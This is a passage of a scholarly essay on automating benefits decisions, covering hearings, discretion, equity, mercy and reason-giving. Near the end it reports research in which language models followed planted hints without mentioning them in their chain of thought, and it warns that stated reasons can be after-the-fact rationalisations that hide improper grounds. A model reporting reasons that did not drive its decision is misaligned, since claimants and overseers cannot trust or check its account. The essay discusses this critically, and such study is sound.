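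A hearing before a machine can seem worthwhile partly because people extend social habits to computers. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, people rated a computer more gently when that computer asked for the rating than when a person did.

The type of decision may matter too. A 2018 experiment described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) found that people thought algorithms about as fair as managers for mechanical tasks such as scheduling, but less fair for hiring and evaluating staff. Chen and colleagues found no such pattern across their three stories. In *Fair governance with humans and machines*, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Pascal Langenbach asked about decisions by public bodies, including school admissions and the relocation of refugees. Participants rated fully automated decisions the least fair. They gave the highest ratings to decisions in which a human was closely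 involved and used a machine's prediction, above those a human made alone.

A more recent experiment bears on the two justifications for hearings, although it concerns employers. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked them to choose one from each pair. The systems varied at random in who decided, whether a rejected applicant could have a human review the decision, and what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, from 10 to 30 percent. If people want an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, they should want it more when mistakes are common.

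The appeal made people about 16 percentage points more likely to choose a system, and this hardly changed with the error rate. Involving a human in the original decision raised that likelihood by about 27 points, roughly as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30 percent to 10. The appeal's steady effect fits the idea that people value a hearing partly for its own sake. Wang and colleagues point out that it also fits another explanation, that people may trust an appeal less when the system around it keeps making mistakes. The choices were also hypothetical, and the appeal was free. A job seeker can apply elsewhere, but claimant A can't take her claim to another benefits agency.

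Some psychologists have tested directly whether machines can make people feel heard. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak reported in 2024 that people who described a personal situation felt more heard by replies from a language model than by replies from other people, but felt less heard when they learned that a machine had written the reply. In 2025 Matan Rubin and colleagues published nine studies with more than 6,000 participants. A language model had written all the replies, but people found them more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. These findings support Sales and Yeung, at least for now. But the studies used supportive messages between strangers, and a claimant who wants her benefit back may care less about warmth.

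### What perceived fairness can prove

The experiments are useful evidence about consequences. If most people think fully automated decisions are unfair, an agency that adopts them should expect more complaints and perhaps less cooperation. The experiments are also relevant to any argument that appeals to how people feel, such as the claim about the subjective experience of a human listener. If claimants came to feel just as well heard by a program they knew was a program, that claim would be much weaker, and Huq's suspicion about passing preferences would be more plausible.

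Fairness ratings are much weaker evidence about what anyone has a right to. Older experiments, which Wang and colleagues mention, found that people think a procedure is fairer if they have had their say, even when they speak too late to change the decision. An agency could exploit this by adding a free-text box to its form and never processing what claimants write. Its ratings might well go up, but it would have wronged every claimant who used the box.

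Conversely, a right does not disappear because few people support it. Prisoners are unpopular, and a survey in 2013 might have found that most of the public were content for the Parole Board to decide cases on paper. That would not have been a reason to refuse Osborn his hearing, because his claim was about how the board had to treat him, whatever the public thought.

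## Discretion and judgment in individual cases

A hearing does a claimant little good unless the person who hears her can act on what she says. Legislatures often give officials this discretion deliberately. Sales quotes a standard textbook's explanation that "relatively little can be done merely by passing Acts of Parliament", because too many details depend on cases that have not arisen yet. McCann's *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* describes how Canada's parliament set up expert boards in the early 1900s to deal with railways, grain supply and international waters because the cabinet lacked both the capacity and the expertise.

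Some powers need no judgment. Vancouver issues a dog licence to any owner who supplies the required information and pays, and McCann sees no difficulty in leaving that to an algorithm. But the city also has muzzle rules for dogs with "a known propensity" to attack without provocation, and somebody has to decide whether that describes a dog that once bit a child who was pulling its tail. A single statute may contain both kinds of power. Canada's 1917 income tax law set a formula for the tax but left a minister to decide what depreciation allowance was reasonable.

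### Why rules run out

Drafters cannot remove the need for judgment by writing longer rules, as Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961). General words have clear cases and doubtful ones, a feature he called open texture. His example is a rule that bars vehicles from a park. An ordinary car is clearly a vehicle, but a child's electric toy car may or may not be.

Hart gave two reasons why rules cannot settle every case in advance. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and because they have not foreseen a case, they have not settled what they want in it. In his example, lawmakers banned vehicles from a park to keep it quiet, but never considered how much quiet they would give up so that children could enjoy their toys. When a child brings a toy car, somebody has to choose between quiet and play, and that choice makes the rule's aim more definite.

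Claimant B's case has both problems. Suppose her father, who had nobody else to care for him, died on day 27. "Good cause" clearly covers a claimant who was unconscious all month but not one who could not be bothered, and B falls between them. The form takes ten minutes, she found time to collect prescriptions, and other carers manage to report on time. But someone who sleeps three hours a night is unlikely to think about forms, and she reported within four days of her father's death.

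More facts would help only up to a point. Even if the agency knew how B spent every hour of that month, it would still have to decide whether "good cause" means that she was unable to report or that nobody could fairly have expected her to. She fails the first test and probably passes the second. The purpose of the deadline favours excusing her, since a report one day late does the agency very little harm. But if the agency excuses everyone who has had a terrible month, the deadline will have little effect. The case for excusing B looks stronger, though a careful official could refuse her without misreading anything.

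The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin disagreed with Hart about such cases. He thought that even hard cases have right answers, and that judges find them by asking which reading best fits and justifies the law as a whole. On Dworkin's view, an official who decides B's case is trying to discover the right answer, whereas on Hart's view she partly chooses the answer.

### The rule against fettering discretion

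An agency that faces the same choice thousands of times will want a policy. English law allows this on a condition that the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set out in *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971). The minister could make grants towards new industrial equipment, but his ministry had a policy of refusing them for items that cost less than £25. It refused British Oxygen grants for gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, on which the company had spent over £4 million. The company argued that the minister had fettered his discretion by binding himself to a fixed rule. The House of Lords rejected this argument. Lord Reid held that an authority may have a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, provided it is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say", though it need not hold an oral hearing.

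The rule against fettering discretion comes close to stating this section's argument as law. In the words of an older judgment that Sales quotes, an authority may not "pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases". Strictly, the rule protects discretion, whereas "good cause" is a standard. If the agency adopted a policy that caring for a relative is never good cause, B's best argument would be that the agency had misread the regulation. If the statute instead said that the agency "may" continue her benefit, she could rely on the rule directly.

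If coded rules give people no way to raise a new point, the agency is applying a policy while refusing to listen to them. Sales therefore thinks it may be unlawful to hand a discretionary power to an automated system unless the person who holds the power oversees it. He suggests that agencies might use AI only as an aid, for example to flag cases for an official to study. For oversight to be meaningful, the official must have considered the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the result. Sales also doubts that AI is suited, at least for now, to judging whether someone is "of good character" or a "danger to the community".

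Yet the doctrine does not require an official to review every file. The minister could have applied his £25 rule to refuse ten thousand claims for cheap equipment, as long as somebody would consider an applicant who had a new point. For benefits, this supports giving claimants like B a way to get from the program to an official, but it gives little reason not to automate the rest.

English courts have also come to value consistent policies more. In *Mandalia* (2015), a student from India applied to stay in Britain with bank statements covering 22 days instead of the required 28. Under Home Office policy, officials were supposed to ask for missing documents in such cases, but the official refused him without asking. The Supreme Court held that he had a right to have his application decided under the policy. A simple program would probably have treated him better, because it would have sent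 the request automatically. Sales accepts that automated systems can help agencies keep to their policies. The Supreme Court has not, however, gone as far as making equal treatment a free-standing rule of administrative law. *Mandalia* and *British Oxygen* are compatible. An agency should apply its policy unless there is good reason to depart from it, and it must be willing to hear such reasons.

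### Whether a decision needs a mind

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered whether an agency has decided anything if nobody thought about it. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. The official handling the request typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter stated that the office would accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, a "payout figure" that included interest. The official did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed money and paid on time. The tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed most of the interest.

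All three judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would clear the whole debt. But two of them held that the office had never decided to waive the interest. They said a decision generally needs both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act that expresses it. The official had concluded only that Pintarich could have more time to pay. They accepted that this might seem unfair but thought such a mix-up was unlikely to happen very often.

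Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take the result for a decision. If the official had dictated a letter and signed a mistyped version without checking it, the letter would have bound the agency, and Kerr saw no reason to treat a computer template differently. He thought that the human mental process behind a decision might soon be "an artefact of the past", and he doubted that cases like this would stay rare.

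Defenders of human officials might cite the majority in Pintarich, which made thinking part of what a decision is, but that test let the tax office disown a letter on which Pintarich had relied. Huggins warns in *Addressing Disconnection* that where a statute lets courts review only "decisions", an agency that fully automates a discretionary power may escape review, which creates a "perverse incentive" to remove people from the process. If a program stopped B's benefit, she could be left with no income and no decision to challenge. Many Australian statutes, including the one on social security, now authorise computers to make decisions on an official's behalf. That should reduce the risk, although Huggins thinks it also complicates the law.

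The tax statute lets the office waive interest if special circumstances make that fair and reasonable. Huggins also objects to the template on the ground that no set of if-then conditions can capture such a power. This is a better argument for human judgment than the majority's definition of a decision. That definition comes from a case about when a refugee tribunal's decision had become final, and nobody in that case doubted that the tribunal member had thought about it. So *Pintarich* describes what decisions have usually involved, but it does not explain why the thinking matters.

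### Individual justice

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), the computer scientist Reuben Binns uses the term "individual justice" for the idea that a decider should assess each case on its own merits instead of generalising from other cases. The decider must be open to any fact that turns out to matter, including facts that nobody expected. A model takes in only the features it was built to use, and it treats people who share those features alike. Individual justice therefore needs a human who can notice what the model leaves out.

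Adding features does not solve the problem. A box for people caring for a parent would help claimant B, but the next claimant may have been nursing the neighbour who brought her up. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, draws a similar contrast in the courts between predictive algorithms, which rely on insights about a population, and the law, which has traditionally tried to evaluate the individual. Binns recognises that individual justice has a drawback, because officials who judge each case afresh may treat similar people differently.

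The idea needs some revision before it can support much, because taken literally it forbids comparing cases. An official does compare cases when she excuses B for being as unable to leave her father's bedside as another claimant was to leave her own bed. Huq's point that officials also generalise applies here too. In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach offer a version that allows comparison. They argue that under structural injustice, algorithms on their own lack a "sufficiently nuanced model of which cases count as relevantly similar". B's case could depend on this kind of judgment, since it is unclear whether she is more like the woman in hospital or the woman who forgot.

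It is also doubtful that officials reliably supply what the model lacks. An official with a list of six accepted excuses and a target of twelve files an hour may refuse B as predictably as a program would. Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that even a decision tree drawn by hand is an algorithm, and cites a form with which English prisons assigned prisoners to categories. The fettering rule developed because ministers and officials kept applying policies without listening. Diver would reply that a court can at least order the official to look beyond the list, but that possibility doesn't show that officials usually do so.

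The premise about models has become outdated faster, since a language model can consider excuses that nobody listed in advance. It still generalises from its training text, but officials also learn from past cases what a good excuse looks like. The important question is how well language models apply a standard to facts, and there is now some evidence on that.

### How language models apply standards

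Most of this evidence concerns reasonableness, the standard American law most often uses to judge conduct. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions to 26 language models and 500 people. One was how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home for repairs. About half the people gave a reasonable figure and the rest an ideal one, while the models gave only reasonable figures. The models' answers often fell within the range of the people's, but the spread of answers differed significantly on 20 of the questions, usually because the models agreed with one another more closely. Most models, for example, gave 24 hours for the landlord's notice. Patel and colleagues conclude that models occasionally treat a variable standard as a fixed rule.

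The models' answers also tended to favour the government. The median answer for how long it could detain an immigrant before deportation was 10 days among people and 90 days among the models. For the wait before a criminal trial, the median was 6 weeks among people and 12 weeks among the models. Overall, the models' answers resembled those of older, white, male and more educated people slightly more than those of other groups.

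A lean towards the government would be a serious fault in a benefits office, where the government is a party to every case. But the detention figure may have a different explanation. American immigration law sets a period of 90 days for carrying out a removal order, and the models may have reproduced that number. The agreement among the models may not mean that they ignore circumstances, either. Everyone answered identical questions, so the wider spread among people reflects disagreement rather than sensitivity to circumstances. The models received only the question and an instruction to give a number without reasoning. A model that answers "24 hours" might give a different figure if the prompt mentioned a burst pipe.

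In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) varied the facts by repeating three published experiments on how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts, using language models in place of the people. The nearly 10,000 simulated decisions came from separate sessions, so a model could not adjust one answer to match another. The models reproduced some patterns that contradict legal textbooks. When judging negligence, for instance, they gave more weight to what people normally do than to the costs and benefits of taking more care, as the human participants had. However, they were better at identifying which facts matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters, and they exaggerated some effects and understated others.

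That weakness matters for claimant B. A model would very probably pick up that nobody else could look after her father. But her case depends on how much weight this should get when the form takes ten minutes, and Arbel's results give less reason to trust how a model weighs facts. Both studies also measure agreement with lay opinion. If the regulation uses "good cause" in a narrower or wider sense than the public would, a model could match the public and still get the law wrong.

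A model can misapply a standard by treating it as a fixed rule, as GPT-5 may have done with the open-ended test in Posner and Saran's car accident experiment, or by deciding on grounds that the law does not supply. *JusticeAxis* (2026), a benchmark for legal judgment, places good adjudication between "rigid rule application and ungrounded discretion" and scores models against reference answers written by lawyers. An agency would need a similar benchmark for its own regulation before it relied on a model to assess excuses.

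### Ability and authority

Even if models overcame these weaknesses and weighed B's circumstances as well as the best officials do, McCann would still object that an algorithm is not itself a site of discretion. On this view, where a legislature expects discretion, the organisation using the algorithm has to preserve it through people who can exercise it and who commit themselves to the result. If the agency uses a system that estimates B's chance of being excused, the manager who sets the threshold at 70 percent instead of 50 exercises discretion over every carer at once. An official who can take B's file out of the queue exercises it over B alone. McCann fears that this commitment will disappear as software comes between people who used to deal with each other directly. In B's case, the manager would have picked a percentage and the official would have followed a recommendation, and neither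 would think she had refused B.

McCann may mean that a machine cannot really choose between competing aims, and can only produce the output that a person who had chosen would produce. This is the same claim Tasioulas makes about commitment, and language models make it harder to be sure that the claim is true.

Read as a claim about authority, the argument does not depend on what machines can do. A stranger on a bus might judge B's case more wisely than the official, but his opinion would not restore her benefit, because the law gives that power to the agency. A language model is in the same position until somebody with the right to do so gives it a role. Legislators who wrote "the agency may" or "good cause" decades ago were not thinking of software, and courts will have to decide whether such words allow an agency to delegate the choice to a machine.

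How much this matters depends partly on the dispute between Hart and Dworkin. If Dworkin is right that B's case has a right answer, there is a strong case for using a model that finds it more often than officials do. If Hart is right, somebody has to choose how far to relax the deadline for people in B's position, and greater accuracy does not settle who that should be. A model would also make the choice for all such claimants at once, and its choice would depend partly on how a private company trained it. That looks like making a rule without the procedure agencies normally follow.

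The agency could avoid much of this by making the choice itself. It could publish guidance saying that caring for a dying relative is good cause if nobody else was available, use the model to apply the guidance, and have an official consider the case of anyone who raises a new point. A legislature could go further and authorise the software to decide, as Australian statutes already do for some decisions. This would answer the objection from authority, at least formally. But unless the guidance was detailed, the legislature would also be giving the model's supplier some influence over what "good cause" means.

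## Equity and mercy

Published guidance on "good cause" could settle claimant B's case, because that dispute is about what the regulation means. It would not help claimant C, whose income never changed, or claimant D, who forgot. C can argue that stopping her benefit would not serve the deadline's purpose, while D can only ask the agency to let her off so that she can keep her home.

An official who excuses B is interpreting the rule. One who excuses C is practising equity, which means correcting a general rule where applying it would defeat its purpose or do an injustice its makers did not foresee. One who excuses D is showing mercy, because the rule applies to D just as its makers intended. All three women keep their benefit, but each decision requires more power than the last and a different justification if somebody objects.

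### Aristotle on equity

The classic account of equity is in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws have to be written in general terms, but on some matters no general statement is right every time, so a lawmaker writes for the usual case. In an unusual case, the person deciding should "say what the legislator himself would have said had he been present" (*Book 5*). Aristotle compares the result to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of each stone. He regards equity as a kind of justice, and a better kind than the letter of the law, so someone who asks for it is asking for justice rather than a favour.

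The test is harder to apply than it sounds. If the drafters of C's rule wanted only to catch changes of income, they would presumably have written in an exception for her, as the drafters of the American rules did. But they may have foreseen cases like hers and chosen a flat deadline anyway, because checking everyone's income would cost too much. In that case the rule is working as intended, and an official who makes an exception is replacing the drafters' choice with her own.

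Equity can also count against a claimant. Tasioulas (2003) points out in *Mercy* that general rules cover too few people as well as too many. Suppose a regulation requires a claimant to report only a change of address, and her income triples while she stays in the same home. The purpose of the rule is a reason to stop her benefit, but she has done everything the published law required. Tasioulas argues that criminal courts should use equity to reduce penalties but not to increase them, because people are entitled to rely on the standards the state declared in advance. A benefits office has good reason to observe the same limit.

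### From equity to mercy

In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle says that equity involves separating crimes from misfortunes and errors of judgement, and being "merciful to the weakness of human nature". Nussbaum (1993), in *Equity and Mercy*, builds on this connection between equity and mercy. The Greek word for equity, *epieikeia*, covered both judgement that fits the particular case and a tendency to leniency, and Nussbaum thinks the two belong together. Someone who follows a wrongdoer's history and motives as closely as a reader follows a character in a novel will usually judge her more gently.

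The reason, as Tasioulas summarises it, is that people face so many obstacles to keeping the law that a closer look reveals mitigating facts more often than damning ones. An official who looked closely at D's case might learn that she had moved to escape a violent neighbour and had eleven other forms to fill in that month, but also that she had ignored three reminders. Nussbaum's claim is about what officials usually find when they look closely, so D might not benefit.

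Tasioulas distinguishes equity and mercy more sharply. Equity means treating someone as she deserves, given all the relevant facts. Mercy means treating her less severely than that, out of concern for her. The difference is easy to miss in D's case, because her supporters will want to say that no legislator could have meant a woman to lose her home for being one day late. If they are right, equity is enough to help her. But if the drafters discussed exactly this case and accepted the result so that people would take the deadline seriously, there is nothing in the rule to correct, and only mercy can help her.

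Tasioulas warns that where officials have no room for mercy, they stretch other categories to get the result they want. In his example, lawyers who want a lighter sentence for a woman who killed her partner after years of abuse may feel pressure to say that she was mentally ill, even if she was not. In a benefits office, a kind official might similarly write on D's file that she had been unwell.

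### What forgiveness means in benefits and tax

An agency can forgive in several ways. It can waive a penalty, such as a fine for a late tax return, or the interest on a tax debt. Joseph Pintarich thought the Australian tax office had waived the interest on his. An agency can also write off a debt, such as an overpayment it could lawfully recover, or overlook a missed deadline and restore the benefit, as D hopes.

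Legislatures and agencies have written some equity and mercy into rules. The US Social Security Administration may let a claimant keep an overpayment if she was not at fault and recovering the money would defeat the purpose of the program or be "against equity and good conscience". The US tax authority commonly waives the penalty for a late return if the taxpayer has a clean record for the previous three years.

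In *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State*, Ranchordás (2022) argues that digital government is making forgiveness rarer. Officials at a counter used to overlook some first mistakes, but online systems mostly don't. This does the most harm to the people most likely to make mistakes, including those who are ill, old, very poor or unused to computers. Ranchordás proposes a duty to forgive in exceptional circumstances, under which an agency might excuse a missed deadline, allow more time for evidence, hold another hearing, or have to prove for itself whatever its system flagged.

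Two recent legal changes in Europe allow some mistakes to be excused. A French law of 2018 recognised a right to make a mistake once, though Ranchordás notes that its conditions are narrow and that it may offer less protection than it appears to. In 2020 the Dutch Council of State, which had been strict about time limits, accepted that special circumstances can sometimes excuse people who rely on a government portal and miss an appeal deadline.

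Her two main examples of harsh automation support her argument less well than these proposals do. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authorities demanded tens of thousands of euros from thousands of families, in some cases after a simple administrative error. But a statute required parents to repay the whole amount, and a parliamentary committee found that the administrative courts had applied it even more harshly than its wording required. Human officials and judges took part throughout and seldom relented. In Michigan, the MiDAS system falsely accused 34,000 people of unemployment fraud. Since they had done nothing that called for mercy, they needed the agency to get its facts right.

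Ranchordás is also more cautious about exceptions than the word "forgive" suggests. In a later chapter, *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State* (2024), she rejects granting large numbers of exceptions or extending deadlines, because this would conflict with consistency, efficiency and the rule of law. She has in mind circumstances that explain why a person could not have acted better. That describes claimant A in her hospital bed and perhaps B. D could have acted better, so much of what Ranchordás calls forgiveness would not apply to her.

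### Why administrative law leaves little room for mercy

Barkow (2008), in *The Ascent of the Administrative State and the Demise of Mercy*, attributes Americans' growing distrust of pardons and jury nullification (a jury's power to acquit someone it believes is guilty) only partly to harsh politics. She also points to the growth of administrative law, which taught lawyers to regard unreviewable power over individual cases as the definition of lawlessness and to rely on courts alone to prevent unfair results. A governor need not give reasons for a pardon, and jurors have no legal training, so both powers seem outdated.

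If Barkow is right, agencies had made their decisions much less merciful before they bought any software. When managers want like cases decided alike and a reviewable reason on every file, an official finds it hard to let D off. A program that refuses D may therefore replace an official who would also have refused her. Barkow still defends unreviewable leniency in criminal cases, which she distinguishes from agency work. Yet even for pardons, her later co-written article, *Restructuring Clemency*, recommends uniform standards, better data and a new commission, which it calls "a better machine of mercy".

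Immanuel Kant was more hostile. He called equity "a mute divinity that must not be heard", in a phrase Tasioulas quotes. Kant imagined a servant whose yearly wages have lost much of their value by the time he receives them. The servant may have a fair grievance, but the contract does not cover it, and Kant thought a court could not rule on terms nobody had set. He was harsher about mercy, arguing that a sovereign who pardons a crime against one of his subjects displays his own splendour and does that subject a grave injustice.

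Yet Kant made exceptions that suit a benefits office rather well. He allowed a judge to consider equity where the judge's own rights were at stake, and a ruler to pardon wrongs against himself. He did not object to a creditor forgiving a poor person's debt, since the creditor gives up only what is his. An agency that writes off an overpayment resembles that creditor, and there is no victim seeking justice. But the agency's money belongs to the public, so an official needs a legislature's permission to give it up.

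A more common complaint is that mercy treats people unequally. Suppose two women forget the same deadline and face the same eviction, but only one gets a lenient official. According to First Things' *Shying Away from Mercy*, Hume, Beccaria and Bentham feared that mercy was arbitrary and would weaken deterrence. Bentham preferred to trust written codes.

Huq argues more narrowly that the hope of mercy is a poor basis for a right to a human decision, because nobody is entitled to mercy. American constitutional law likewise treats pardons as discretionary. In 1981 the US Supreme Court held that Connecticut prisoners serving life sentences had no constitutional right to know why a board had refused to shorten their sentences, even though it had granted most such requests. A passage reproduced in LLRX's *Clemency and The Vanishing Point of Decision Making* (2014) describes a request of this kind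 as "nothing more than an appeal for clemency".

Huq's argument shows that D has no right to be let off, but she may still have a right to ask. Tasioulas also doubts that offenders have a right to mercy, but suggests that they have a right to present a case for it, much as a job applicant may have a right to fair consideration but not to the job. If D has that right, whoever considers her case must have the power to grant mercy, though this doesn't settle whether the decision-maker must be a person.

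### Leniency that follows reasons

Tasioulas's answer to the complaint about inequality is that mercy isn't a whim. It responds to grounds that recur from case to case, and he lists four:

- The offender had a terrible upbringing.
- She acted under unusually severe pressure.
- She is already suffering some grave misfortune that the full punishment would make cruelly worse.
- She has sincerely repented and reformed.

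The third ground for leniency covers a father who failed to fit a smoke detector and then lost his whole family in a fire. He deserves the penalty, but imposing all of it would be cruel. Tasioulas thinks that when such a ground is strong enough, the judge has a duty to be lenient, both in that case and in others like it.

In some cases, the reasons for severity and for mercy are so different in kind that neither outweighs the other. The sentence may then depend on which judge hears the case. Tasioulas suggests that legal rules could settle some of these cases in advance, but a rule may force a judge to act against her deepest convictions.

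Tasioulas defines mercy in terms of criminal punishment. Stopping D's benefit, unlike punishment, isn't meant to condemn her, but the structure of his argument still applies. The agency has a sound reason to apply its deadline, and D's imminent homelessness is a different kind of reason not to.

The reply is strong enough to create a problem for anyone who wants human officials to keep deciding when to show mercy. If mercy has recurring grounds, an agency can list them and give the list to a machine.

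### Whether a machine's leniency is mercy

Suppose the agency programs its system to overlook every first missed deadline. D keeps her benefit, and so does a claimant who forgot but has a sister with a spare room. Neither has received mercy, because a first late report no longer carries a penalty. The new rule is more generous, but a woman who forgets twice, eleven years apart, still faces the penalty that D faced under the old one.

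Any mercy in this system must come from the people who designed it, and it depends on their reasons. For Tasioulas, leniency counts as mercy only if it comes from concern for the person who would otherwise suffer, so a state that shortens sentences to empty its prisons is lenient without being merciful. The agency's managers may have chosen leniency because they calculated that fighting appeals costs more than it saves in benefits, or because they wanted to spare people in D's position. In the second case they could be merciful, just as someone who sets up a monthly payment to a food bank is generous even though a computer sends the money. However, they would have shown that mercy months before D's case, and not to D or anyone else in particular.

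Suppose the agency instead uses a language model, tells it which grounds count, and has it weigh each plea. D writes about the eviction notice, and the model restores her benefit. This is more than a generous rule, because nobody could have said in advance exactly who would succeed. The model can also take account of a misfortune that no designer thought of, if its instructions allow that. It is uncertain whether the model would give such a misfortune the right weight, since the models in Posner and Saran's war crimes case differed in whether they responded to sympathy at all.

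Even a model that weighed every plea well might lack the concern that Tasioulas requires. He connects mercy with misfortunes we recognise could happen to us or to people we love, and a language model cannot be evicted. If the model feels no concern for anyone, nobody has shown D mercy, even though the decision matches the one a merciful official would have made. The managers cared about people like her, but none of them has heard of her. Anyone who thinks concern consists only in acting on the right reasons will disagree.

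Trust is a more practical difference. Tasioulas observes that merciful people take a risk, because they often have to accept a story they can't check from someone with a strong incentive to lie. An official who believes D takes that risk with one claimant, but using a model extends it to every claimant at once. When claimants discover that a letter about eviction works, many more will send one, and they will use other language models to write it. The agency will then probably demand a court notice as proof, which will make pleading for mercy another form to fill in. Claimants can learn what works on officials too, but a story that moves one official may not move the next.

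### If the money arrives either way

D's first concern is her rent. If a computer program restores her benefit by Friday, she has much less to complain about than if a sympathetic official takes six weeks. She may even prefer the program, because mercy would leave her obliged to somebody, and she might reasonably want to claim the benefit as a citizen instead of asking for it as a favor. Early modern philosophers came to treat care for the poor as a matter of public justice instead of mercy for reasons of this kind, and few people on benefits would want to reverse that change.

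She misses out on knowing that someone who could have refused her, and had good grounds to, chose not to. Coglianese's conversation with a caring official would not give her this if the official had no power to refuse. Officials lose something too, because someone who spends their days applying a harsh deadline may need to be able to set it aside occasionally to keep their self-respect. Tasioulas adds that mercy is a common good that makes life together more humane. That may be true, but people can also find mercy in families, courts and churches, so it is hard to say how much of this good depends on benefits offices.

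A claimant loses most when she does not get the money, either because she has forgotten a second time or because the model's instructions exclude her misfortune. She needs an official who may go beyond those instructions, and Barkow's history suggests that agencies were reluctant to give officials that power long before they had machines.

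## Giving reasons and answering for a decision

When an agency refuses to excuse a claimant, she will usually ask why. She may want an explanation of what caused the result, a justification showing why it is right in law, or answerability, meaning that someone takes responsibility for the decision, will defend it to her, and will correct it if the defence fails.

Explaining a decision, justifying it and answering for it are different things. If a program stops claimant A's benefit, "the software subtracted one date from the other and got 31" fully explains the decision. It doesn't justify it, because the regulation excuses lateness for good cause and the claimant was in hospital. A law student could write a sound justification for stopping claimant D's benefit without knowing how the agency reached its decision. An official can answer for a decision she now thinks was wrong by admitting the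 mistake and reversing it.

Lawyers have seldom needed to separate the three. Sales notes that British public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, but that a statute may impose one and courts add one where fairness requires it. In 1993 the House of Lords held that a Home Secretary who set a prisoner's minimum term had to show "how his mind is working". That phrase covers both explanation and justification, which made sense as long as people made every decision.

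### Tasioulas's four questions

According to Tasioulas, reasons help the person who receives them understand the decision, check it against the law and challenge it, and they give her some assurance that the decider took her arguments into account. He asks four questions about whether a machine can supply such reasons, mainly with deep-learning systems in mind.

Tasioulas first considers whether an explanation is available. A supplier may know how its system works but keep this secret to protect its product or to stop people from gaming it. In other cases nobody knows, because the system has revised itself in response to new data in ways its makers can't fully follow. Tasioulas cites the law professor Emily Berman's observation that more complex and powerful algorithms are likely to be more opaque. An agency may therefore have to choose between the most accurate system and one it can explain.

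Even if an explanation exists, the claimant may be unable to understand it. An engineer might show how each of four hundred inputs raised or lowered claimant B's chance of being excused until it reached 34 percent, but B could do very little with that information.

Tasioulas also asks whether the explanation is the kind that could justify the decision. His example is a system that told pictures of wolves from pictures of huskies by the snow in the background. Its answers may have been mostly right, but snow doesn't make an animal a wolf. A benefits system could go wrong in the same way. Suppose claimant A posted her late form from the hospital, and the system excuses her because late forms with that postmark were usually excused in the past. It would also excuse a man who lives across the road from the hospital and posted his form late because he forgot.

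Tasioulas leaves out part of the wolf example. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, who published it in 2016, deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether an explanation would help people notice the fault. Ten of 27 students trusted the classifier before they saw which parts of the pictures its answers were based on, and three trusted it afterwards. So an explanation that doesn't justify a decision can still be valuable, because it can reveal that the system relied on something irrelevant.

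Finally, Tasioulas asks whether the justification helped produce the decision. A system may give a sound legal argument that had no influence on the result, and sometimes one system decides while another writes the explanation. He calls this a "fool's gold" version of giving reasons. Volokh deliberately asks his AI judge only for reasons that support its result, and avoids saying that it should explain why it reached that result.

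A stated reason that did not affect the decision can harm claimants. Suppose a language model refuses claimant B, and the letter says that her brother could have looked after their father. B proves that her brother was abroad all month. If the brother never affected the result, the model may refuse her again on some new ground, and she will have spent weeks rebutting a reason that made no difference. An invented reason can also hide an improper one, such as her surname.

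On similar grounds, English courts ordinarily don't let officials add new reasons after a decision. Sales explains that even honest decision-makers may reshape their reasons to meet a challenge. He thinks courts could in principle be more flexible about software, which often can't supply reasons at the time of the decision. But he thinks they should scrutinise late reasons closely if the official accountable for the system can't explain the result herself.

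### Whether a model's stated reasons drive its answers

A letter from a language model appears to satisfy most of Tasioulas's requirements, since it gives reasons in plain English that refer to the regulation. The remaining question is whether those reasons produced the decision, which researchers have studied in some detail.

Many models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In a common experiment, researchers add a hint to the question, such as a note that an expert favours answer C, then check whether the model switches to C and whether its chain of thought mentions the note. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises several such studies, in which models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it. In one of them, from 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used about 25 percent of the time,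 and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 percent. Those models are old now, but work from 2026 gives another reason for caution, finding that a model may keep producing reasoning long after it has settled on its answer.

More encouragingly, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also reports that a model's stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, much as a person needs paper for long division. That should help with a claim that depends on adding up eleven months of irregular income. It is less reassuring for claimant B, because a model could probably decide whether there was "good cause" without writing anything down first.

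*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) divides faithfulness into three conditions. A chain of thought is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if it captures everything in the input that bears on the answer, and necessary if changing it would change the answer. In a benefits office, the equivalent of a hint might be a clerk's note on B's file that says "sounds like an excuse". Suppose the model refuses her after writing two careful paragraphs about carers that never mention the note. The paragraphs may be sufficient, since anyone who read them would expect a refusal. But they are incomplete if the note affected the decision. If the model would have refused her whatever the paragraphs said, they were also unnecessary and amount to a rationalisation.

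An agency can test for this. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more self-consistent, describes changing the factors a model called decisive and checking whether its answer changes accordingly. If the model says it refused B because of her brother, the agency can delete the brother from the file and run the model again. The paper also proposes training models to pass such tests, so later models may do better. But B receives a letter, not the chain of thought, and the model may write that letter after it has decided, so the agency would have to test the letter as well.

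### Nevada's unemployment appeals

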